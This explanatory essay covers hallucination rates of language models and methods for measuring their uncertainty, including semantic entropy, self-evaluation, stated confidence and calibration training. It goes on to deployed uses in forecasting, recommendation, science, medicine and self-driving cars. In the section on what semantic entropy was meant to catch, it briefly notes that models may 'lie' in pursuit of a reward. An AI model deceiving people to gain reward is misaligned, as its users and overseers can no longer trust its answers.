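Google's models have not always been cautious. Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88%, compared with 48% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. The rate for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 38 percentage points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. OpenAI's rate fell from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly (Artificial Analysis,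 2026). The later rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that such gains can partly reverse, although Artificial Analysis changed its questions in between.

Within a few releases, a developer can therefore greatly change how often its models guess without greatly increasing what they know. This supports Kalai and colleagues' view that guessing depends heavily on what training rewards. The rates cannot show which training methods caused the changes, or whether any of them came from the Bayesian literature.

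A low rate alone does not make a model good. On an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, and a program that refused every question would score 0%. A good model abstains specifically on the questions it would have got wrong.

Gemini 4 Carbon seems to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong. It had the highest net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong), 54, and gave wrong answers to 11% of the questions it didn't get right. Together these figures imply that it got about 59% of all the questions right and 5% wrong, so about 93% of the answers it gave were right. If it had refused questions at random, it would have had to be able to answer about 93% of all the questions correctly to reach that figure, and no model on the leaderboard had an accuracy above 68%.

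The model that got 68% right was Claude Fable 5.1. Its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong, or roughly 69% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. It gave more right answers than Carbon but over four times as many wrong ones. Fable 5.1 therefore scores higher than Carbon under ordinary marking but lower under the firm's, and the two would tie if each wrong answer lost a little over half a point. A researcher who checks every answer might reasonably choose Fable 5.1, but Carbon is the better choice for someone who acts on the answers without checking them.

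Some leaderboards have begun to change the way Kalai and colleagues wanted. Version 4.0 of Artificial Analysis's main index dropped MMLU-Pro, one of the nine right-or-wrong tests in their survey, and added AA-Omniscience, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The firm's current legal test gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

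Published hallucination rates are still hard to compare across tests. Fortune found from archived copies that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2% and then changed the figure (*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, 2026). Artificial Analysis reported 51% for the same model, which is so much higher that the two figures almost certainly measure different things.

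Abstaining is also easier on short factual questions, where a model can refuse the whole question, than in a long answer, where it has to decide about every claim. HalluHard, a test by Swiss and German researchers, uses conversations about law, medicine, research and programming, each with two follow-up questions. Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, gave false information in about 60% of cases without web search and 30% with it, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. On the research questions, web search reduced the share of references with errors from 38.6% to 7%. The share of claims that the cited source did not support fell only to 29.5%, from 83.9%, so even with web search the model often cited a real paper for something the paper did not contain.

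## How is uncertainty measured in large language models?

Uncertainty measures for large language models estimate whether to trust a single answer, whereas a hallucination rate describes how a model behaves over thousands of questions. Researchers make these estimates by generating several answers to the same question and comparing them, by asking the model how confident it is, or by training a small classifier on the model's internal activations.

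### Why the probability of the words misleads

A language model gives each token a probability, and multiplying these together gives the probability of the whole answer. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) explains that this product is a poor measure of confidence because two different sentences can mean the same thing, whereas an image classifier's classes exclude each other. In the paper's example, a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The entropy of these three wordings is 0.94 nats (units based on natural logarithms), and it would be the same if the second answer were "Rome". Adding the two Paris answers together gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats.

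The product also falls as an answer gets longer, even if the claim stays the same. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of five tokens has a probability of 0.59 and one of 20 tokens has 0.12. Researchers often correct for this by averaging the tokens' log-probabilities, although Kuhn and colleagues see little theoretical justification for doing so. A false statement can also consist of very predictable words, such as "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", an example from *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023).

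### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues proposed measuring how much a model's answers differ in meaning, which they called semantic entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed the method further in *Nature*. It has three steps:

1. Put the same question to the model several times, usually ten, and let it pick each token at random according to its own probabilities.
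2. Sort the answers into groups with the same meaning. Another language model compares each new answer with one member of each existing group. If each answer entails the other, they belong together. An answer that matches no group starts a new one.
3. Compute the entropy over the groups:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of group c, which in the simplest version is the share of the answers in that group. If ten differently worded answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1, the semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80 nats. Counting each wording separately would give ln 10 = 2.30 nats, the highest value possible with ten answers. The simplest version needs only the text of the answers, so it works with commercial models whose probabilities are hidden. The full version adds up the token probabilities within each group, and Farquhar and colleagues found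 that the two versions performed about equally well.

Entailment has to hold in both directions because one answer can be more specific than another. "She was born in Paris" entails "She was born in France", but not the reverse. The comparison also includes the question, since "Paris" alone is not a complete statement. When Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand, their grouping model was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

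Some of the method's remaining mistakes come from grouping answers too strictly. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave only the year, 1998, and others gave the full date, 1 October 1998, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the question as uncertain.

### The tests in *Nature*

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with the random numbers used to pick the tokens. For example, a model sometimes correctly named the target of the drug sotorasib as KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly named it as KRAS G12D.

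"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion weights on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school mathematics. To provoke mistakes, the tests left out the reference passages that normally accompany some of the questions. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790 for telling wrong answers from right ones. Entropy calculated over exact wordings instead of meanings scored 0.691. Asking the model whether its own answer was true, after showing it some solved examples, scored 0.698. A classifier trained on the model's activations to recognise wrong answers scored 0.687, and it did worse on types of question it had not been trained on.

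An AUROC of 0.790 is high enough to help decide which answers to check first, but not high enough for a hospital to use the rest unchecked.

Semantic entropy is harder to measure in longer texts, because a regenerated sentence may be about the person's family when the original was about their job. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and checked 150 of the claims by hand, finding 45 false. A language model split each biography into claims and wrote six questions that each might answer, with a separate set for every claim. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the method averaged the semantic entropy over the six questions. This found false claims better than either of two ways of asking GPT-4 about them directly, although one of these did slightly better once the most doubtful 20% of claims could be discarded.

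That procedure requires 18 extra answers per claim, or 2,700 for the 150 claims, in addition to the work of writing questions and comparing answers. Even for a single short answer, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Semantic Entropy Probes* that measuring uncertainty takes five to ten times as much computation as ordinary generation, which they call a major obstacle to adoption.

### Reading the value from the model's activations

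Kossen and colleagues tried to avoid the extra samples by training a simple linear classifier, or probe, to predict whether the semantic entropy would be high or low. The probe's input is one hidden state, the long list of numbers that a layer of the model produces as it processes text. Training the probe requires ten sampled answers per training question, but it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Once trained, the probe adds almost no computation.

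The probe often distinguished high from low semantic entropy, with AUROCs from 0.7 to 0.95 for hidden states in the later layers. It worked nearly as well on the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, so a system could decline a question without first generating an answer. When the researchers gave the small model Llama-2-7B a passage that contained the answer, accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimate also fell, although it had not been trained with such passages.

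Kossen and colleagues also compared the entropy probes with probes trained directly on whether answers were correct. On familiar types of question, both detected errors about equally well. On new types, the entropy probes scored 2 to 11 AUROC points higher, depending on the model and the length of the answers. The entropy probes did not match full sampling. The researchers suggest that uncertainty is easier than correctness to read from a model's hidden states because uncertainty is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on the outside world.

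### Asking the model

Another approach, which takes less compute, is to have the model evaluate its own answers. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, did this. Its co-authors included Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who had helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. For the paper's first measure, P(True), the model answers a question and is then shown the question and its answer with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". The probability it assigns to option A is its confidence.

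P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually near 50% when the prompt had no solved examples, and adding them improved the calibration. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped, more with short answers than with programs or long mathematical solutions. For instance, the model might be shown Thomas Jefferson twice and three other presidents once each, and then judge whether James Monroe was the third president. The model can then also use the agreement between samples to evaluate the answer.

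Their other measure, P(IK), for "I know", is the model's estimate, before it answers, of how likely it is to be right. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each training question and trained the model to predict what share would be correct. After training on trivia alone, the largest model had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions, but only 0.687 on writing Python functions and 0.606 on completing stories. Its Brier score on the stories was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 50%. Training on stories as well lowered its score on them to 0.108.

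Verbalized confidence is simpler still, because the user just asks the model for a percentage. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) hoped this would avoid the damage post-training does to a model's probabilities. They compared stated percentages with the share of ten sampled answers that agreed. They also tried asking for four guesses, each with a probability, because considering alternatives makes people less overconfident. The table gives the ECE.

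| Model and questions | Agreement of samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, trivia | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.054 |
| ChatGPT, school science | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| ChatGPT, common misconceptions | 0.451 | 0.389 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4, trivia | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4, school science | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4, common misconceptions | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

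Stated confidence was better calibrated than agreement in every row, and asking for four guesses usually improved its calibration a lot. But all three methods were poorly calibrated on questions about common misconceptions. Agreement did worst, with an average gap of about 45 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, presumably because the models kept giving the same popular wrong answer.

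Xiong and colleagues were less optimistic. On school mathematics, the models they tested mostly stated confidences between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, but were right much less often. Larger models did better. In a comparison of ways to tell right answers from wrong ones, methods that used only the models' text had an AUROC of 0.522 and methods that used internal probabilities had 0.605, so neither was far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Even a well-calibrated model can fail to separate right answers from wrong ones, just as a forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every day is well calibrated if it rains on half the days, but cannot tell wet days from dry ones.

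### Results on newer models

Tests on more recent models give mixed results. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 methods on five models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. It scored each method by how much accuracy improves as a system discards the answers with the highest uncertainty. A perfect ordering scores 1 and a random one 0. On questions with one right answer, stated confidence scored 0.611, second only to a method related to semantic entropy, at 0.644. Semantic entropy itself scored 0.589, barely above the plain probability of the answer's words at 0.580. Semantic entropy's large advantage in the *Nature* tests may therefore not carry over to other models and questions.

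Methods that measure agreement between answers did better in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which compared 21 methods on trivia, mathematics and programming, using DeepSeek-V3 and models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families. The two best methods overall both measure the degree of similarity between sampled answers instead of sorting them into groups. The results still depended on the task and on whether the model reasoned before answering.

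Stated confidence can also be almost unrelated to accuracy. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) asked ten small open models to estimate their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The correlation between estimated and true accuracy averaged 0.04. This test was harder than that of Goloburda and colleagues, who used mostly larger models and asked for their confidence after they had answered.

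Post-training makes it hard to apply results from one model to the next. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), several studies found that post-training can change a model's stated confidence even when it improves task performance. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) cites evidence that modern models are often overconfident and that reinforcement learning can make this worse. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) therefore treats a stated percentage as one noisy observation, to be weighed with others. It adds that even well-calibrated confidence prevents errors only if it changes what the model does. None of the three comparisons above included the leading models of late 2026.

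### The same wrong answer every time

Suppose a model gives the same false answer ten times. All ten answers fall into one group with a probability of 1, so the semantic entropy is ln 1 = 0. Ten identical correct answers would also score 0. No method based only on agreement can distinguish the two cases, which is dangerous because the false answer gets the lowest possible uncertainty score.

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) base a general criticism on this in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*. Clustering algorithms group data without knowing the correct groups. Chen and colleagues argue that semantic entropy does the same with answers, and that it measures how consistent a model is with itself rather than whether it is right. The result also depends on settings that have no known correct value, such as the number of samples, the sampling temperature and the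 strictness of the entailment test.

They also show that popular methods disagree about which answers are uncertain. On science questions for a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, they compared the 10% of answers that each method rated most uncertain. The overlap between semantic entropy and P(True), measured as the shared answers divided by all the answers on either list, was 0.080. If each list had 100 answers, about 15 would be on both, compared with about 10 if the lists were random. The overlap doesn't show which method is wrong, and one of them could still be good. But a hospital that used one method to choose which answers its doctors should check would get a mostly different set if it switched to the other.

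The word "just" in the title is an overstatement. Chen and colleagues concede that P(True) doesn't compare several answers. They call it clustering because answers with high and low P(True) lie in separate regions of their plot of the model's hidden states, but that would be true of many good classifiers. Semantic entropy's score of 0.790 in *Nature* also shows that agreement among answers contains some information about truth. The criticism is strongest as a warning about how researchers test these methods. A method can have a good average over many questions even if it misses every confident falsehood, so Chen and colleagues want tests made up of such falsehoods.

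Measuring uncertainty by how well answers agree can also make a model seem uncertain when it knows several right answers. Goloburda and colleagues give the example of naming an animal that lives in the desert. If a model answers camel, scorpion and lizard on three attempts, semantic entropy would be high even though every answer is correct.

To measure this, they wrote 539 sets of three related questions, which people then checked. In each set, one question had a single right answer. Another had several, such as a request to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. The third left out so much context that the model should ask what the user meant. The table shows scores on the single-answer questions, the questions with several right answers, and a mixture of single-answer and unclear questions.

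| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | Mixed with unclear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the words | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All 16 methods got worse in both harder settings. The performance of stated confidence fell furthest when several answers were right, which is surprising because a model asked for a desert animal could state that "camel" is correct without comparing samples. A single uncertainty score also isn't enough for a system to choose the right response, which depends on the source of the uncertainty. A model that lacks knowledge should abstain or look the answer up, one with several good answers should give any of them, and one with an unclear question should ask for clarification.

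### What calibration training teaches

Chen and colleagues recommend training on answers that people have marked right or wrong, so that confidence depends on more than consistency. To test what models learn from such training, Yax and colleagues fine-tuned their ten models, with a probe attached, to predict their own accuracy on questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The correlation between predicted and true accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73 on new topics.

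Yax and colleagues then checked whether the models had learned to predict accuracy or consistency. They define accuracy on a question as the probability the model gives to the right option, and consistency as one minus the ratio of the entropy over the options to its maximum. The two differ when a model is confidently wrong. If it gives 97% to one wrong option out of four and 1% to each of the others, its accuracy is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88.

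On medical questions, one trained model's predictions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model gave high predictions for many questions that it almost always got wrong. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, which is chance with four options, although its accuracy on many questions was lower. On arithmetic, the correlation was stronger with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

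The result seems to depend on how closely the test questions resembled the training questions. The arithmetic tests were very similar to the training problems, while the medical tests covered specialties absent from training. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on medicine or general science, their predictions also followed consistency. Across more than 38,000 test questions, predictions were closer to true accuracy for questions that resembled the training data and closer to consistency for those that did not.

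So the models apparently learned which familiar topics they were good at, and otherwise relied on how concentrated their answers were. This fits the earlier findings that P(IK) transferred poorly from trivia to stories, and that Kossen and colleagues' probes transferred better when they predicted semantic entropy than when they predicted correctness. In each case, what was learned about when the model is right applied mainly to questions like those in the training data. This is a problem for the safety argument, because warnings matter most on unfamiliar inputs.

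Yax and colleagues suspect that a model may be unable to detect its confident errors from the inside, since it can be as confident in a false claim learned from its training text as in a true one. Their evidence comes from small models answering multiple-choice questions without reasoning first. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives a possible counterexample. A tiny Qwen model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer to a mathematics question, but its hidden state resembled those of uncertain answers. This suggests that some confident-looking errors leave traces that sampling misses, though a single example doesn't show how often.

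### How much the method was meant to catch

Farquhar and colleagues said from the start that semantic entropy does not help when a model is consistently wrong because of its training data, makes systematic mistakes in reasoning, or "lies" in pursuit of a reward. They think these failures have different causes and need different remedies. By this standard, the method is not meant to detect repeated falsehoods, which it gives a score of zero.

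The overall score also doesn't show how well semantic entropy might detect arbitrary errors, the kind it is meant to catch. Suppose, for illustration, that 65% of a model's errors are arbitrary and semantic entropy detects them with an AUROC of 0.95. If it does no better than guessing on the other 35%, its overall AUROC is 0.65 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.79. A result like the one in *Nature* could therefore come from a method that works very well on some errors and not at all on others.

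The reply is fair, but it limits what the method can contribute to safety. A user who sees "low uncertainty" beside an answer will probably take it to mean the answer is right. The seriousness of this problem depends on what share of errors are arbitrary, which can change as models improve. Farquhar and colleagues inferred that confabulations were a main category of error in the models they tested. Ou and colleagues found that larger models had lower uncertainty scores. If developers remove arbitrary errors faster than consistent ones, semantic entropy will catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

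### What came from Bayesian deep learning

Semantic entropy came directly out of the Bayesian deep learning community. Gal, who had introduced Monte Carlo dropout, co-wrote all three Oxford papers on semantic entropy. Sebastian Farquhar, whose thesis Gal supervised, co-wrote the first and was lead author of the one in *Nature*. Kuhn and colleagues also kept the original safety motive, citing Amodei and colleagues on why safer AI needs reliable measures of uncertainty. Outside this group, Xiong and colleagues compare sampling several answers to Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles.

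The researchers still measured predictive entropy, generated several predictions to see how far they differed, and had the model decline to answer when they differed too much, but they dropped the posterior over the weights. All ten answers come from a single set of weights, so semantic entropy requires no change to training. Kuhn and colleagues expected an ensemble would probably do better, but training several large language models often costs too much. Liang and colleagues add that outsiders often cannot access a model's weights. Bayesian low-rank adapters keep a distribution over a small part of the weights, though Ou and colleagues rate their computing demands as high.

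Kuhn and colleagues also decided against mutual information, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, because they considered it too hard to estimate for very large models. The paper in *Nature* does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Mutual information measures disagreement between weight settings, and the method uses only one, so the standard formula would class all semantic entropy as aleatoric, even when it arises because the model lacks a fact. The method therefore does not distinguish a question about an unknown birthday from a request to name any desert animal.

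Returning to an ensemble might not fix this. If every member had learned to give each of the 365 possible birthdays an equal probability, their predictions would be identical, and the epistemic uncertainty would again be zero.

### Agents that take many steps

Methods that score a single answer don't transfer easily to the long chains of actions that language models increasingly carry out as agents. One option is to multiply the confidence in each step, as Xiong and colleagues did for steps of reasoning. If a model is 99% confident in each of 20 steps, the product is 82%. If its true success rate per step is 95%, the product is only 36%, so slight overconfidence in each step becomes large overconfidence in the whole task. McAllister and colleagues raised a similar concern about errors accumulating across the components of a self-driving car. Multiplying also treats the steps as failing independently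 and any failure as ruining the task, but an agent can sometimes notice a mistake and undo it.

Sampling has practical limits here too. Running a long programming task ten times takes ten times as much computation, and an agent can't send an email or delete a file ten times to see whether the results agree. Two programs may differ in every line and both work, so grouping programs by meaning is harder than grouping two names for the same city. Ou and colleagues point out that several attempts can reach the same result through reasoning that differs and contradicts itself.

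An agent has more ways to respond to uncertainty than a chatbot that can only answer or refuse. Liang and colleagues list asking the user to clarify the request, revising an answer that the available documents may not support, and reviewing doubtful reasoning. Each response needs a different signal, but Liang and colleagues find that most research still tests only whether uncertainty estimates predict if an answer is correct.

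## Where have uncertainty estimates been put to use?

Companies have used uncertainty estimates in routine work since at least 2017, though seldom for safety. *Deep and Confident Prediction for Time Series at Uber* (Zhu and Laptev, 2017) describes an error estimator based on Monte Carlo dropout that "runs in production at Uber-scale". Wenzel and colleagues' claim, in their paper on cold posteriors, that there were "no publicized deployments" of Bayesian neural networks in industry as of early 2020 was therefore slightly too strong.

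### Alarms at Uber

The ride company Uber tracks millions of metrics and wants an alert when one behaves strangely, since that may mean an outage. A network forecasts the metric and puts a 95% interval around the forecast, and a value outside the interval sets off an alarm. The width of the interval depends on

η = √(η₁² + η₂²)

Here η₁ is the standard deviation of the predictions across a few hundred dropout passes, and η₂ is the network's typical error on data held back from training. If η₁ is 3 and η₂ is 4, then η is 5 and the interval extends 9.8 on either side of the forecast.

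Only η₁ comes from the Bayesian method, and intervals based on it alone contained the true value too rarely. Uber reported a test on daily trips in eight cities. With dropout only in the last part of the network, the 95% intervals contained the true value 78% of the time. Adding dropout to the part that summarises the past month raised this to 90%, and adding the noise level, η₂, raised it to about 95%. Gal and Ghahramani had derived the noise level from the prior, but Zhu and Laptev measured it because they wanted their intervals to contain the true value as often as stated.

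On 100 hand-labelled metrics, Uber's system caught all 17 real anomalies with a precision of 80.95%, which implies 21 alarms, four of them false. Those four are 4.8% of the 83 normal metrics, close to the 5% expected from a 95% interval. At that rate, a million normal metrics would produce about 48,000 false alarms per check, so Uber presumably needed a further filter. Across all Uber's metrics, precision was 4% better than with the previous makeshift method.

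The forecasting network was small, with at most 128 units per layer. The calculation took under ten milliseconds per metric, far less time than Kendall and Gal's street-scene network needed.

In the safety argument, high uncertainty triggers a warning, but at Uber it widens the interval and so suppresses warnings. New Year's Eve was the most uncertain of six American holidays, and a wider interval that night spares engineers from investigating numbers that are odd but harmless. But a real outage that night also has to be bigger to trigger a warning.

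This refutes Wenzel and colleagues only if Monte Carlo dropout counts as a Bayesian neural network. Uber called it one, but critics who deny that dropout gives a valid posterior would disagree.

### Choosing what to show people

A company that recommends videos or adverts gets data only on the ones it shows. If a network that gives only a point estimate underrates a new video, nobody sees the video, and the company never collects the data that would correct the mistake. High epistemic uncertainty about the video gives the company a reason to show it anyway.

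Twitter's engineers tested this idea on adverts. In *Deep Bayesian Bandits* (2020), Guo, Ktena and colleagues used dropout only in the second-to-last layer, so most of the network ran once and only the end ran 100 times. They ranked each advert by the fifth highest of its 100 predicted click rates, which favours adverts with more uncertain predictions. In a two-week live test, with 2% of the traffic for each model, the new system served 2% more adverts, but revenue was flat and the product metrics did not directly improve. Because the system used the high end of its range of predictions, it also overpredicted clicks, and the engineers had to scale its scores down to avoid problems in other software.

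In their earlier simulation, ten separately trained networks raised the click rate 139% above that of random choice. The dropout version, which needed less computation, raised it by only 82%, less than the 92% from a plain network that did no exploring. With much longer training beforehand, the dropout version reached 129%.

Jeon, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Epinet for Content Cold Start*, had better results with Facebook's short videos. Most of them worked at Meta, which owns Facebook. They ruled out ensembles, which they thought would need about 100 networks, and dropout, because of Osband's objection that its spread need not shrink as data accumulate. Instead they attached a small extra network, an epinet, to an ordinary one:

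f(x, z) = g(x) + σ(x, z)

The ordinary network g makes a prediction from x, which describes the user and the video. The epinet σ also receives z, a list of five random numbers, so different draws of z give different predictions for the same video. Training is meant to make these predictions agree where data are plentiful and let them differ where data are scarce. The system draws one z and proposes the videos that score highest under it, a method called Thompson sampling.

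Suppose viewers like a well-known video 1.2% of the time, and the estimate for a new one is 0.9% with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. A recommender that used only point estimates would always choose the well-known video. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, a random draw from the new video's distribution exceeds 1.2% about 27% of the time, so a recommender that uses such draws shows the new video to some viewers and its estimate improves.

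The live test ran for five days with about 12 million users in each group, and recommendations for the comparison group used a point estimate. The epinet increased impressions of new videos by 17% overall. Likes per impression rose most for the videos that the fewest people had seen. The epinet was tested at one early stage of the system, and a separate ranking program still selected which proposals users saw. Jeon and colleagues write that many recommendation systems in production use only a point estimate, so exploration of this kind was still unusual in 2024.

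### Scientific predictions

Papamarkou and colleagues list research applications of Bayesian deep learning from drug discovery to astrophysics, but acknowledge that Gaussian processes remain the preferred choice in scientific discovery. The standard method of computing a Gaussian process's exact posterior takes time that grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so it is infeasible for a million experiments but easy for 200, which is closer to the number chemists often have.

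A common rule for choosing the next experiment is to pick the one with the highest predicted result plus two standard deviations. If catalyst A has a predicted yield of 70% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and catalyst B has a predicted yield of 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points, then A scores 74 and B scores 80, so the chemist tries B. The advocates' case for Bayesian uncertainty succeeded in choosing experiments, but with models other than deep networks.

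Elsewhere in science, a deep network has provided useful confidence estimates without a Bayesian posterior. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, gives every amino acid in a prediction a confidence score from 0 to 100. The scores come from an extra output of the network, trained to predict how closely each part will match the shape found by experiment. Biologists use them to decide which regions of a predicted protein to rely on. Very low scores are also informative, because they often mean that a region has no fixed shape.

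Weather forecasters had their own way of estimating uncertainty long before deep learning. They run a forecast many times from slightly different estimates of the current weather, and if it rains in 20 of 50 runs, they can announce a 40% chance of rain. In 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a machine-learned version alongside its physics-based one. Its designers trained the network with a proper scoring rule and gave it random noise as an extra input. The forecasts differ because of the noise and the starting conditions, not because the weights are drawn from a posterior.

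In all of these cases, the estimate informed a decision that people already had to make, such as whether to page an engineer or which experiment to run. There were also many correct answers to check the estimates against. Uber sees the true value of a metric within minutes, forecasters see the weather within days, and AlphaFold could be trained on decades of measured protein structures. Engineers could therefore check the estimates and correct them by whatever means worked, as Zhu and Laptev did with η₂, without needing an exact posterior. Most individual mistakes also did little harm, although a bad storm forecast is an exception.

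### Medicine

Doctors have more to lose from a wrong answer and may wait years to learn that it was wrong. Researchers have mostly used stored data to study referral, in which a network's least certain cases go to a specialist. In a 2021 benchmark by Band and colleagues, one of the medical examples that Papamarkou and colleagues cite, networks check photographs of the retina for signs of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. A good method leaves few mistakes among the photographs that are not referred. This measures how well the uncertainty estimates pick out likely mistakes, but not whether a clinic would miss fewer cases, which also depends on how long the specialist's queue is and what she does with the referrals.

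In the Swedish mammography trial that Gommers and colleagues reported in January 2026, software changed how radiologists worked by scoring each scan from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read the scans that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10. The score measured how suspicious a scan looked, whereas advocates of uncertainty estimates wanted to refer scans that the software was unsure about. A scan that the software could not interpret might still score 3 and be read by only one radiologist, though having at least one radiologist read every scan was a safeguard.

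Language models are a harder case because they answer fluently whether or not their answers are correct. In health care, they do not express uncertainty by default, although some interventions improve this, according to *Can AI Say "I Don't Know"?*, DeBonis's September 2026 article about the research of Andrea Sikora, a critical-care pharmacist at the University of Colorado Anschutz.

### What happened to self-driving cars

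Kendall and Amar Shah, another Cambridge doctoral student, founded Wayve in 2017, according to Platinum Media Group (2026). Kendall wrote in the title of his post that same year that deep learning was not good enough for safe AI. In mid-2025 he said in Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* that the key question was how to deal with things a system has not seen before, and that he knew of no better technology for this than deep learning.

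The two statements are compatible, because a Bayesian neural network is also a deep learning model. But the emphasis has moved from recognising unfamiliar situations to handling them. Wayve investor Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan says the company's cars drove in more than 500 cities without tuning for each one, and credits training data from over 70 countries.

In Arm's *Tech Unheard Episode 6*, Kendall still describes driving as a decision problem that involves "dealing with uncertainty". In a November 2025 interview, Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, he said that Wayve's cars slow down in fog and edge forward at blind turns. He called this behaviour emergent and attributed it to training with a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next on the road.

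That is close to what he and his colleagues wanted in 2017. But it does not show whether the car computes an uncertainty estimate, since a network that learns from human driving could slow down in fog simply because people do. Wayve's design also removes the connections between components, which is where the Bayesian argument applied. In the intersection example, a perception component had to pass its uncertainty estimate to a prediction component. Wayve uses one network from sensors to controls, so engineers do not have to decide what one component should pass to the next.

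Wayve does look for unfamiliar inputs, but it uses them to choose training data. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that his team searches its recordings for unusual events and for situations the system handles badly, then trains on them. A detector that misses half of the unusual recordings is still useful for this, and a false alarm wastes only a little computation, whereas a false alarm during driving could make the car brake on a motorway.

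Waymo's driverless taxis rely partly on a separate layer of onboard software that verifies the path a network proposes, according to the company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). This check can reject a dangerous path even when the network is fully confident in it, which an uncertainty estimate could not do. Waymo also reports a more than tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers, but that record cannot show how much of the reduction is due to the sensors, the simulations, the second check or any estimate of uncertainty.

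Waymo's cars also refer some cases to people. When traffic lights fail, the cars should treat the junction as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request a "confirmation check" first (Waymo, 2025). During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions and requested so many checks at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited in streets that were already jammed. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that a system that treats each car separately may struggle to free them in the right order.

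Waymo's explanation does not include how a car calculates when to send a request, which could be based on a network's probability or a fixed rule about unlit signals. Either way, a surge in requests can exceed what the operators can handle. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one request an hour, and 20 operators each take a minute to answer one. The operators can answer 1,200 requests an hour, which is enough. If each car sends five requests an hour during a power cut, 3,800 will be unanswered after the first hour.

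The usual rule for abstention assumes that every referral has the same loss. If a wrong answer has a loss of 10 and delays raise the referral loss from 2 to 6, the confidence threshold for answering should fall from 80% to 40%. A car that keeps the 80% threshold when a blackout causes such delays is too cautious, even if its confidence is perfectly calibrated. After the outage, Waymo said it would update its software to handle power failures better, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025).

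### What regulators ask for

Regulators have mostly not asked for uncertainty estimates. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and providers to state that accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee and override these systems. Neither article requires a confidence estimate for each prediction, although a doctor who knows only that a system is right 95% of the time cannot tell which patients it is likely to be wrong about.

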